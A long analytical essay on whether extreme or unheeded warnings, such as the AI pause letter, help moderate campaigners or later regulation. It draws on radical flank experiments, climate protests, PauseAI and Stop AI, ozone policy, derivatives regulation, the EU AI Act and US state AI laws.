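When the first animal rights group was peaceful, giving it a radical agenda raised support for the second group from 4.90 to 5.12. That rise of 0.22 is almost as large as the 0.24 that radical tactics produced overall. The P value of 0.717 doesn't reflect this rise because it also covers the groups with radical tactics, where a radical agenda went with a fall from 5.32 to 5.17 that nearly cancels it out.

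But a rise of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. If the four versions had equal numbers of readers, each had about 279, and the published standard deviations (1.65 and 1.78) give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.50. A peaceful group with an extreme demand might slightly harm a moderate group in the same movement, have no effect, or help it twice as much as the tactics involving blood and entrails did. In the climate experiment, the same comparison gives a rise of 1.75 points out of 100, with an interval from about −2 to 5.5.

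Pooling the two experiments gives an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from just below zero to 0.19. Even this may overstate the letter's effect, because the comparison was chosen after the results were known. A study would need about 1,900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, and these experiments had about 279 and 414 per group. So the experiments support the claim that tactics matter more than agendas on average, but they don't show that a polite extreme demand has no effect.

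Support for moderate groups is also the wrong measure of whether the Overton window has moved. A senator could come to like the people who propose safety tests without finding the tests any more acceptable. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics increased support for moderate groups but made no difference to people's answers on wider matters, such as whether they would eat less meat or support various climate policies.

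One real campaign with a radical agenda and peaceful methods gives the theory some support. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman of the campaign that the writer Bill McKibben and his group 350.org ran to make universities sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Schifeling and Hoffman analysed American news coverage of climate change and found that previously marginal ideas, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy while the demand to sell the shares made limited headway. A defender of the pause letter would hope for a similar result. But the campaign took place in the years before the 2015 Paris climate agreement, when journalists had many other reasons to write about carbon taxes, and the United States still has no federal carbon tax.

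Chenoweth and Schock mention a similar finding by the sociologist Deana Rohlinger about American anti-abortion groups. Moderate groups could benefit from the extreme rhetoric of less compromising ones, but had to distance themselves when those groups turned violent.

### Evidence from climate protests

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it had YouGov survey the same people before and after. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 answered the second. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and milder environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the study in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

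The United Nations climate conference COP27 opened the day before the protests began, and it could have raised support for any environmental group. Social Change Lab accepts this, so it bases its case for a flank effect on differences between individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to show a larger rise in support for Friends of the Earth, but they did not become more supportive of climate policies. If general climate news had been responsible, their support for climate policies would probably have risen too.

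That argument is reasonable, but people who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about everyone involved. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have created some of the contrast it measured. The link is weak even at face value. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. The rise in awareness therefore accounts for about 0.02 points, or a third, of the 0.06-point average rise in support.

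In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) judge that surveys around real events support the flank effect only "to a very small extent". They also describe two problems that the experiments left out.

Extreme methods can hide the demand. Just Stop Oil wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, which was also the Labour Party's policy. The group used radical tactics to pursue a fairly moderate demand, which was close to the reverse of the pause letter, whose title stated its demand. In a small survey in July 2023, 83% of 250 people had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted.

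Opponents can also tie the moderates to the radicals. Grant Shapps, then the Conservative energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Simpson and colleagues expected that opponents who did this successfully could reduce or reverse the benefit to moderates, but their experiments didn't include anyone trying to do it. Labour won the next election anyway. In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced an end to its disruptive protests and said it had achieved its demand. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position without the group.

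Other experiments have had mixed results. Dasch and colleagues ran two, in which the radical group differed from the moderate one in its methods but not its demands. In the British experiment, 485 people read about students who objected to a university serving fewer green dishes. Support for the peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the radical group harassed people and injured a security guard. This increase was half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect Simpson and colleagues found.

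In the American study, 455 people read about protests against fracking. Support for the peaceful group was about 0.16 standard deviations higher when the other group rioted and vandalised the mayor's house, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is consistent with Simpson and colleagues' experiments, which found a slightly smaller gain but had enough participants to distinguish it from chance.

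A French experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered study of a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, nearly three times as many people as in Simpson and colleagues' two experiments combined. The study covered a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, the blocking of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. They reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These drops were larger for more extreme protests.

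Disruptive protest is common in France, so a blocked railway may contrast less sharply with an ordinary campaign there than elsewhere. But the respondents evidently disliked the extreme protests, so there should have been some contrast for the moderates to benefit from.

Disruptive protests may not always reduce support for climate policies. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) gave people in Germany invented news reports of a protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. Readers disliked the protest more when it blocked the street than when it took place in the park next to it, but their support for the protesters' demands hardly changed. *Anthropocene*'s "The backlash paradox of radical climate protests" (2025) describes a British experiment in which blockades and spray paint made 511 participants like the activists less but worry more about climate change.

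Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* comes closest to how people really hear about protests, because it used real news articles. It reports preliminary results from a trial based on two years of British press coverage of disruptive environmental protests. The researchers picked 100 articles at random, favouring widely read ones, and compared 2,573 people who had each read one with 649 who had read none. Readers were more likely to name the environment among the country's biggest problems. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3% from 47%, while the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5% from 54%.

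Those results concern policies rather than moderate groups, so they are more relevant to the Overton window than most of the flank studies. They suggest that disruptive protest can make people slightly more favourable to a policy while putting them off the people who campaign for it. The researchers asked twelve colleagues whether the gain in policy support mattered more than the loss of identification with the campaigners. Six leaned towards yes, one leaned towards no, and five thought it was too uncertain to say. The trial tested disruptive protest, though, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a disruptive idea presented in a polite letter.

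Chenoweth and Schock looked at much more extreme tactics, and at whether movements won rather than what people thought of them. They studied 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government or win independence. Of the campaigns that had an armed group fighting alongside them or elsewhere in the country, 46% succeeded, compared with 60% of the rest. That gap could be due to chance. But after adjusting for the size of the country, campaigns with an armed flank drew about 50,000 participants at their peak and the others about 100,000, and bigger campaigns won more often. Chenoweth and Schock treat the figures as suggestive, partly because low turnout might lead people to take up arms, rather than armed groups reducing turnout. An open letter is very different from an insurgency, but the result gives some reason to doubt that extremists generally help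 moderates win.

### Asking for too much first

Some people who defend hopeless demands seem to have bargaining in mind more than contrast. They think that someone who refuses a large request will then be more willing to grant a small one. Psychologists call opening with the large request the *door-in-the-face technique*.

Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders. When the students refused, the researchers asked whether they would take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with about one in six of the students who heard only the zoo request. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment in 2021 and found similarly high rates of agreement.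 An account of the replication published by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, calls the technique "sound science" for fundraisers and salespeople.

The usual explanation is that moving to a smaller request looks like a concession, and the other person feels obliged to make one in return. If so, the technique should depend on the same person making both requests. Cialdini and colleagues tested this in another experiment, where a different person sometimes made the request about the zoo. Only about one in ten students then agreed, compared with about a third of those who had not heard the large request. Each group had only about 20 students, so the drop may be due to chance, but the technique clearly did not work when the requester changed.

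When one organisation publishes an extreme letter and another proposes a modest bill, legislators owe the second organisation nothing, because it has not given anything up. The letter might still help the bill through a radical flank effect, but only by making the bill look moderate in comparison.

The Future of Life Institute could itself have retreated from the large request to a smaller one, but its pause letter made the large and smaller requests at the same time. In October 2025, the Institute's Statement on Superintelligence asked for a prohibition, which a company that had refused to stop for six months is unlikely to have seen as a concession.

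Politics also differs from a conversation on a university campus. The students heard the second request immediately, whereas a bill may come up two years after the letter, before a committee with new members. A student meets the researcher once, but legislators deal with the same campaigners for years and can learn who always starts with an extreme demand. People also agree to things more readily than they act on them. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that the communication researcher Thomas Feeley and colleagues found the technique good at getting people to say yes but far less successful at getting them to give money. Similarly, a senator might praise safety testing at a hearing and then vote against funding it.

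### PauseAI and Stop AI

Campaigners against advanced AI have split roughly as the flank experiments describe. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 and took its demand for a temporary pause from the pause letter. The group forbids its members to break the law. According to *Transformer*'s "A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI", PauseAI says that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. The two groups therefore split over tactics, which was the difference that mattered most in Simpson and colleagues' experiments.

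In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The blockade resembled the milder blockades in the climate experiments, so it might have made PauseAI look more moderate to people who knew about both groups.

The hunger strikes that September are harder to classify. Reichstadter and two others fasted outside AI companies' offices. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London, told *Transformer* in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a one-day protest was no way to put pressure on a company. A hunger strike is drastic, but it is usually legal and hurts nobody except the striker. None of the flank experiments included one, but Joly and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people thought better of rebel groups after reading that they used hunger strikes. Blockades and sit-ins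 had no significant effect. If people felt the same about Trazzi, the strike may have won sympathy for the strikers, which is a different benefit from making PauseAI look mild.

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone linked to Stop AI. Stop AI said a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. PauseAI's American branch said it had never worked with Stop AI, but Transformer reported that PauseAI had organised a protest the year before with the man Stop AI named.

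A moderate group benefits from contrast only if people can tell it apart from the radicals, which is not easy here. The groups have similar names, they demonstrate outside the same offices, and some people have been involved with both. When Transformer described both in one article, PauseAI supporters wrote in to complain that it had labelled them "anti-AI". If readers of a specialist newsletter need the difference explained, voters who see a brief television clip are unlikely to notice it.

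Most voters may not have heard of Stop AI or PauseAI. A large majority of British adults already knew of Just Stop Oil when Social Change Lab looked for a flank effect, whereas PauseAI's largest protest by February 2026 had drawn about 300 people. Any effect of Stop AI on PauseAI's reputation is therefore probably limited to people who follow AI closely, such as company staff, specialist journalists and a few legislators. These people are few but important, and they are also the least likely to need an extreme group for comparison to see that PauseAI is law-abiding.

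Cathy Rogers, a research consultant at Social Change Lab, told Transformer that radicals can help by making a topic more salient, so that "all boats rise", or harm everyone if they turn violent. Her example was Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked it, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing much more attention to insulation, after which milder groups made progress. This help came from attention and would not require anyone to compare the radicals with the moderates, so a letter that gets into every newspaper could provide it too.

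Whether a group counts as moderate also depends on what it is compared with. PauseAI looks moderate beside Stop AI but radical beside ControlAI, which lobbies British politicians and holds no demonstrations. All three look radical beside a senator who wants companies to publish their safety tests. The pause letter gained a radical flank almost immediately, when Yudkowsky proposed in TIME that states should be willing to bomb forbidden data centres. It would be interesting to know whether people who read both viewed the letter more favourably as a result.

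No published study appears to have tested the radical flank effect for AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds (2025)* comes close, measuring support for slowing AI down separately from support for banning some kinds of AI, including systems smarter than humans. But it was not designed to test whether hearing about a ban makes people more willing to accept a slowdown.

In a simple test, researchers could randomly give people a letter asking for a permanent ban, a letter asking for a six-month pause, or no letter, and then ask them all about a bill requiring safety tests. Simpson and colleagues warn that reading about two groups in quick succession exaggerates the contrast, so the researchers could make the test more like politics by waiting a week before asking half of each group. They would also need a version in which an opponent calls the bill the first step towards the ban.

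## Do unheeded warnings help later regulation to pass?

Even if a warning makes a safety bill look moderate, someone still has to get it passed. Legislators often fail to act on a reasonable proposal for years and then adopt it within months, when the warning behind it is no longer recent.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon described how specialists float ideas for years before a policy window opens. He thought an idea was more likely to last that long if it was technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the specialists. To turn the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month AI pause into law, somebody would have to define the models it covers, choose an inspector and set a penalty. In April 2023, the institute followed the letter with *Policymaking in the Pause*, which expanded its milder requests into seven policy recommendations.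 If a window opened, these recommendations would be more useful to a legislator than the letter.

A warning can also put people on notice. American negligence law generally requires a company to take reasonable care against harms that a reasonable person would foresee. If its executives received a dated warning of the harm, they can't easily claim that it was unforeseeable. Officials can be in a similar position when a statute obliges them to act on a known danger. But the warning has to be fairly specific. For example, a letter about losing control of civilisation gives little notice that a particular chatbot will leak hospital records.

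Officials may also cite a warning to justify acting. This effect is the easiest to document, since speeches and official letters are public, but it is the weakest evidence that the warning helped regulation pass. People cite whatever supports their decisions, even decisions they have already made.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. Molina and Rowland argued that the gases drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs radiation that causes skin cancer. That September the two chemists called for an end to the release of CFCs.

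Governments partly heeded the warnings about CFCs. Oregon banned CFC aerosols in June 1975, according to NJIT's timeline, *Additional Dates of Interest*. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the theory that CFCs deplete ozone but advised the government to postpone regulation. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (1977) cited the Academy's report as the reason. In March 1978 three agencies banned nearly all CFC aerosols. A later Environmental Protection Agency rule, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), describes the ban as a response to the initial research.

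Acting on part of a warning can delay action on the rest. The American ban on CFCs in aerosols cut the country's CFC consumption by nearly half. But manufacturers increasingly used CFCs in refrigerators, foam and solvents, and by 1985 American consumption was above its pre-1974 level. *Happy Birthday to the Ozone Layer*, a memoir by a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, describes a general belief that the aerosol ban had solved the problem.

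The warning then acquired legal force. In 1980 the EPA stated in an official notice that CFC emissions were a significant and growing threat to health. The Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to endanger the public by damaging the ozone layer. NRDC sued in 1984, arguing that the EPA's finding obliged it to regulate, and won a settlement that set a deadline for a decision. In June 1987, three months before governments met in Montreal, State Department lawyers Colson and Kennedy (1987) advised in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions* that, given the statements already on the record, "a decision to take no action would not be sustained".

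That advice seems to have mattered outside the legal department. NRDC reports that Edwin Meese, Reagan's attorney general, who generally opposed regulation, came to favour a treaty. He expected the lawsuit to force American companies to give up CFCs with or without a treaty, and without one their foreign rivals would not have to.

This is very good evidence that notice can work, but the conditions were unusual. The record that worried the lawyers consisted of the EPA's official findings, and a scientist's letter to a newspaper would not have triggered the Clean Air Act. Even with those findings, the settlement required only a decision one way or the other, and courts usually deferred to the agency, as Kennedy had pointed out in an earlier memo. The account also comes from a memoir by the lawyer who brought the suit.

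The ozone hole is the obvious rival explanation for the treaty. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve them by 1998. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* reports that international regulation had made little progress before the hole was discovered, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the discovery with spurring governments to act.

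Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, gave a different account in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to a Senate committee. He said that most scientists at the time of the talks thought the ozone hole was an anomaly that did not fit their models and might have a natural cause. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years. In his account, governments accepted real costs on the basis of a theory.

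Benedick had reason to prefer a story about foresight, and a frightening picture can influence a negotiator who officially regards it as an anomaly. But later events help separate the two causes. In March 1988 an international panel showed that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe and Asia, and that CFCs were responsible. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90. So the theory and an unexplained hole were enough to secure a 50% cut, and proof of damage led to the full phase-out and wider controls.

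The ozone hole would also have been much harder to interpret without Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper. The British team had been measuring ozone from the ground and would have found the hole anyway, but they hesitated to publish because the result looked implausible. Software on American and Japanese satellites had been discarding the low readings as errors. By then, the paper had led scientists to spend a decade studying what chlorine does to ozone, so they could identify the cause within three years. Diplomats also already had a convention to which they could attach limits. The warning probably didn't make the Montreal Protocol inevitable, but it is hard to see how governments could have signed a protocol in 1987 without it.

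Militello (2019) offers another explanation in *The Battle of Montreal*: the treaty let the United States impose on other countries a level of protection it already enforced at home. The warning could still have mattered, because the American aerosol ban was a response to it.

It also helped that industry had substitutes for CFCs to sell. NRDC's lawyer recalls a DuPont representative presenting a paper on compounds that could replace CFCs but cost too much to compete with them. He meant to show that there was no practical alternative, but others in the room concluded that there were several, and that they would be competitive once nobody could sell CFCs. A company that has to stop training its largest AI models has no such substitute.

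### Brooksley Born and the derivatives market

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. In the 1990s companies traded many derivatives *over the counter*, meaning directly with one another instead of on an exchange. Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulated exchange-traded derivatives. In May 1998 the agency asked the public whether its rules for the over-the-counter market needed to change.

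The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) barely called for restraint. The agency wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and would also consider evidence for loosening the rules. It left all existing exemptions in force and asked about registration, capital, recordkeeping, reporting and clearing, in which a central body stands between buyer and seller so that neither loses if the other fails.

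Other officials treated even asking the question as dangerous. According to notes described in POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, officials at a meeting that April discussed the fear that the market would move to London. *Lessons Learned?*, a teaching case about the episode, recounts that Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission came out against Born within hours. The Treasury soon proposed a law to stop the CFTC from acting. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), Born urged senators to consider the proposal very carefully.

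Born then got what looked like a policy window. In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for a group of banks to rescue it. Born's agency had asked the right questions four months earlier. *Controversy Dogs Efforts to Regulate Derivatives* (The Fiscal Times, 2010) recounts that Congress responded by temporarily forbidding the agency to act on them. In 2000 Congress deregulated the market for swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments, which made up much of the over-the-counter market. Even after a near-disaster, and with a regulator prepared to act, regulation did not pass when the most respected economic officials in the country opposed it.

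The warning may even have made the law worse. Gary Gensler was a senior Treasury official when Congress passed the 2000 law and later ran the CFTC. According to his *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010), Born's release set off a debate in which some dealers raised concerns about whether their existing contracts were legally secure. Congress then confirmed in statute that swaps were exempt. Dealers had raised the same worry in earlier years, so they might have obtained the law anyway, but Born's questions gave them an urgent reason to lobby for it. For the next ten years, the CFTC had less power over the market than when she started.

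In September 2008 the insurer AIG could not meet its obligations on *credit default swaps*, contracts under which it had promised to pay if mortgage securities and other debts went bad. Taxpayers put about $180 billion into the company. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 then required dealers to hold capital, keep records and report trades, and required clearing for standard swaps. Born's release had covered nearly all of these topics. Gensler told the investigators, "we should have done more at that time".

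The resemblance between Born's 1998 release and the derivatives rules in the Dodd-Frank Act is weak evidence that Congress drew on the release. Gensler pointed out that futures markets had used central clearing since the 1890s, and the older rules for futures covered much of the rest of what they share. Anyone writing a law for swaps in 2009 would have started from those older rules, with or without the release. The crash also explains the law's timing much better than the release does, just as Hiroshima explains the timing of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act. *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (Jickling and Ruane, 2010), a guide written for members of Congress, attributes the new derivatives rules to the crisis.

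Born's warning was more useful for rebutting excuses. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to explain the crash, called the 2000 law "a key turning point" on the way to the crash and rejected "the refrain that no one could have seen this coming". These findings are less independent than they look, because Born was one of the commissioners, and Born (2013) repeats them in a law journal. The commission reported in January 2011, six months after Dodd-Frank became law, so its report cannot have helped to pass it.

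Some people dispute that Born was right. The Heritage Foundation's *Fixing the Dodd–Frank Derivatives Mess* argues that federal regulators already oversaw most of the swaps market through the banks, so a lack of regulation could not have caused the crisis. Gensler answered that nobody had expressly regulated the banks' derivatives business, and that AIG's derivatives affiliate had no meaningful regulation at all. The commission thought that the collapse of the housing bubble set off the crisis and that derivatives magnified the losses.

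Molina and Rowland told governments something that nobody had known. Greenspan and Rubin already had the facts that Born drew attention to, but judged them differently from her. The Clean Air Act also eventually put pressure on the EPA, whereas no statute obliged anyone to act on Born's concerns. The pause letter is closer to Born's release in both respects, because it reported no new discovery about AI and no law required an official to answer it.

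### The European Parliament's answer to the pause letter

On 17 April 2023, less than three weeks after the letter made the news, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act nevertheless answered it with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They included both of the Parliament's lead negotiators, Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, and members of five political groups from the Greens to the conservatives.

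Twelve members of the European Parliament wrote that they shared some of the concerns in the Future of Life Institute's letter, though not its "more alarmist statements". They agreed with its "core message", which they described as the need for "significant political attention". This was a generous reading, because the letter's title was a call for labs to pause, which the twelve did not endorse. They promised to put rules for *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, into the AI Act, and asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit.

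Within weeks of an unheeded warning, legislators with power over a bill cited it and promised to act. Max Tegmark had reason to be pleased, because he told China Daily (2023) that a key goal had been to "mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation".

However, the twelve lawmakers were promising to finish work that had begun before the pause letter. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In December 2022 the EU's governments adopted a negotiating position that included provisions for general-purpose AI. Euractiv reported in mid-March 2023, two weeks before the pause letter made the news, that Tudorache and Benifei had circulated draft obligations for general-purpose AI within the Parliament. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight* reported that a parliamentary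 committee hoped to agree its position by 26 April.

Before mentioning the Future of Life Institute, the European lawmakers wrote in their letter that public access to powerful AI, and its rapid improvement over the previous year, had prompted them to "pause and reflect" on their work. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reports that a group of prominent AI experts had also just made a competing appeal, urging the EU to widen its framework. Timnit Gebru, who helped to lead that appeal, had publicly criticised the pause letter for dwelling on imaginary future dangers.

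In June 2023 the Parliament adopted its position, which included a separate article on foundation models. The rules were nearly dropped again that November, when France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators reached a compromise only in December.

The final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce *systemic risks*, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act's preamble lists possible loss of control among the risks but does not mention the pause letter.

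The letter therefore did not create the rules on general-purpose models. It may have made them stricter or harder to remove, because negotiators who had publicly promised such rules would have been embarrassed to return without them. The rules also address a model's power and not only its use, which fits the letter's concerns, but ChatGPT's success explains that focus at least as well. The Future of Life Institute had also been lobbying for the Act to cover general-purpose systems since 2021. If the Institute deserves credit for the rules, its lobbying may have contributed more than the letter.

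### The British summit

The British government published a white paper on AI on 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter made headlines. It proposed no new law or regulator. Ten weeks later Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a summit on AI safety. The letter may have contributed to this change, but the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and a Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also came in those ten weeks.

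In a speech in October 2023, a week before the summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak quoted the extinction statement. That is direct evidence that officials used a warning to justify acting. Unlike the pause letter, the extinction statement did not ask anybody to stop, so an official could quote it without explaining why he was ignoring a demand.

Sunak then said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". At the summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm, and Britain set up an institute to test models. The declaration was not binding and did not mention either letter. The summit that the European parliamentarians had wanted took place, though with a different host, and they were not the only people who had asked for one.

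British governments have shown no more interest in a halt since then. In January 2026, Lord Hunt and others asked ministers in the House of Lords whether they would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that Britain would be safest as a leader in AI development and deployment, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*.

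### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, build in a way to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement the year before, was an official co-sponsor. This is a documented link between a warning and a bill, but the organisation would probably have lobbied for the bill even if it had never published the statement.

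Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public a false sense of security. On the same day he announced that a group of experts would advise the state. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener drew on it for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after his veto.

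SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Its opening findings name Newsom's expert group as a source of its principles, but not the pause letter. If an unheeded demand helped SB 53, the best candidate is the failed bill SB 1047. Legislators could reuse its definitions, its sponsor tried again, and the governor had publicly committed himself to finding an alternative. The same person also made both the large request and the smaller one, which was not true of the pause letter. Students in the door-in-the-face experiments agreed to the smaller request only when it came from the person who had made the large one.

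The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill in December, and the final law omitted the prohibition. Her office said the law built on California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) states that the New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

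Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The pause letter had also asked for outside experts to audit the labs' safety rules. But legislators usually require audits of banks and public companies, and SB 1047 had proposed them for AI two years earlier, so the Illinois law's timing and its resemblance to one part of the letter are not enough to show that the letter contributed to it.

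California passed SB 53 without a clear counterpart to the ozone hole or the financial crash, so regulation doesn't always need a disaster to pass. But SB 53 cost AI companies much less than Dodd-Frank cost banks or the Montreal Protocol cost CFC makers. Legislators may need a catastrophe only to pass laws that are expensive for industry.

### Disclosure instead of restraint

The most direct American response to the alarm of 2023 was an executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023, which did not last. It required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. The order did not cite the pause letter and, like the AI Act, it had mixed origins. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had given the president plenty more to worry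 about.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing a statute takes a legislative vote. So a warning that persuades only the current president may achieve very little that lasts beyond the next election. States could still copy the order's technical definition after it was revoked. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California used the same threshold in both SB 1047 and SB 53.

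The laws that remain mostly require something different from the measures proposed in the warnings. A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a plan, following it and reporting incidents, while training models of any size. The clauses in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act that would have kept dangerous models off the market did not become law. Europe has gone further. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a systemic risk, though this power applies to particular models and does not amount to a general halt.

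Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that transparency should come first because it will give legislators the evidence they need for stricter rules later. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, answered that this takes too long by Amodei's own forecast. Nearly three years passed between the release of ChatGPT and SB 53, a light law, and Amodei expected powerful AI within another year or two. A warning might well lead to strong regulation after thirteen years, as Molina and Rowland's did, but that would be too late if the danger arrived after three years.

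Competition may explain why legislators chose disclosure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work at the Future of Life Institute, models two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Each state compares the harm from losing control of the technology with the value of winning. If the harm seems small and the states are nearly level, both race, even if they know this may end in ruin. If the harm seems great enough, both would prefer a joint pause, but each still needs to trust the other. A state pauses regardless of what its rival does only if the harm seems greater still. A disclosure law does not depend on anyone reaching these thresholds, because a company that publishes a safety plan gives up little of its lead.

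In the model, the outcome depends on how bad each government *believes* losing control would be, so a warning could in principle change the outcome by changing that belief. Disclosure laws might do the same, more slowly. A developer that must publish its assessment of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents within days creates a dated record of what it knew. After an accident, that record would be much better evidence that the developer knew of the risk than an open letter would be, because it would be specific and the developer would have written it.

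## Do unheeded warnings start research fields?

An ignored warning might produce research more easily than regulation, because a research field can begin with a few dozen people and some funding, while a law needs a majority of legislators. Bill Joy's 2000 essay is a good case to check because the US government published figures for research on nanotechnology's social effects before and after the essay came out.

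### Joy's call for relinquishment

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) ran in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* magazine. Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker. He had become uneasy in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or merge with them.

Joy feared genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules). Their products might copy themselves, so a single accident could spread without limit. A small group could also misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas an atomic bomb takes rare materials and a large organisation. Joy considered colonising space and building defensive shields, but he thought the shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. He instead proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies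 by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wanted inspections to enforce it and an ethical code for scientists modelled on the Hippocratic oath.

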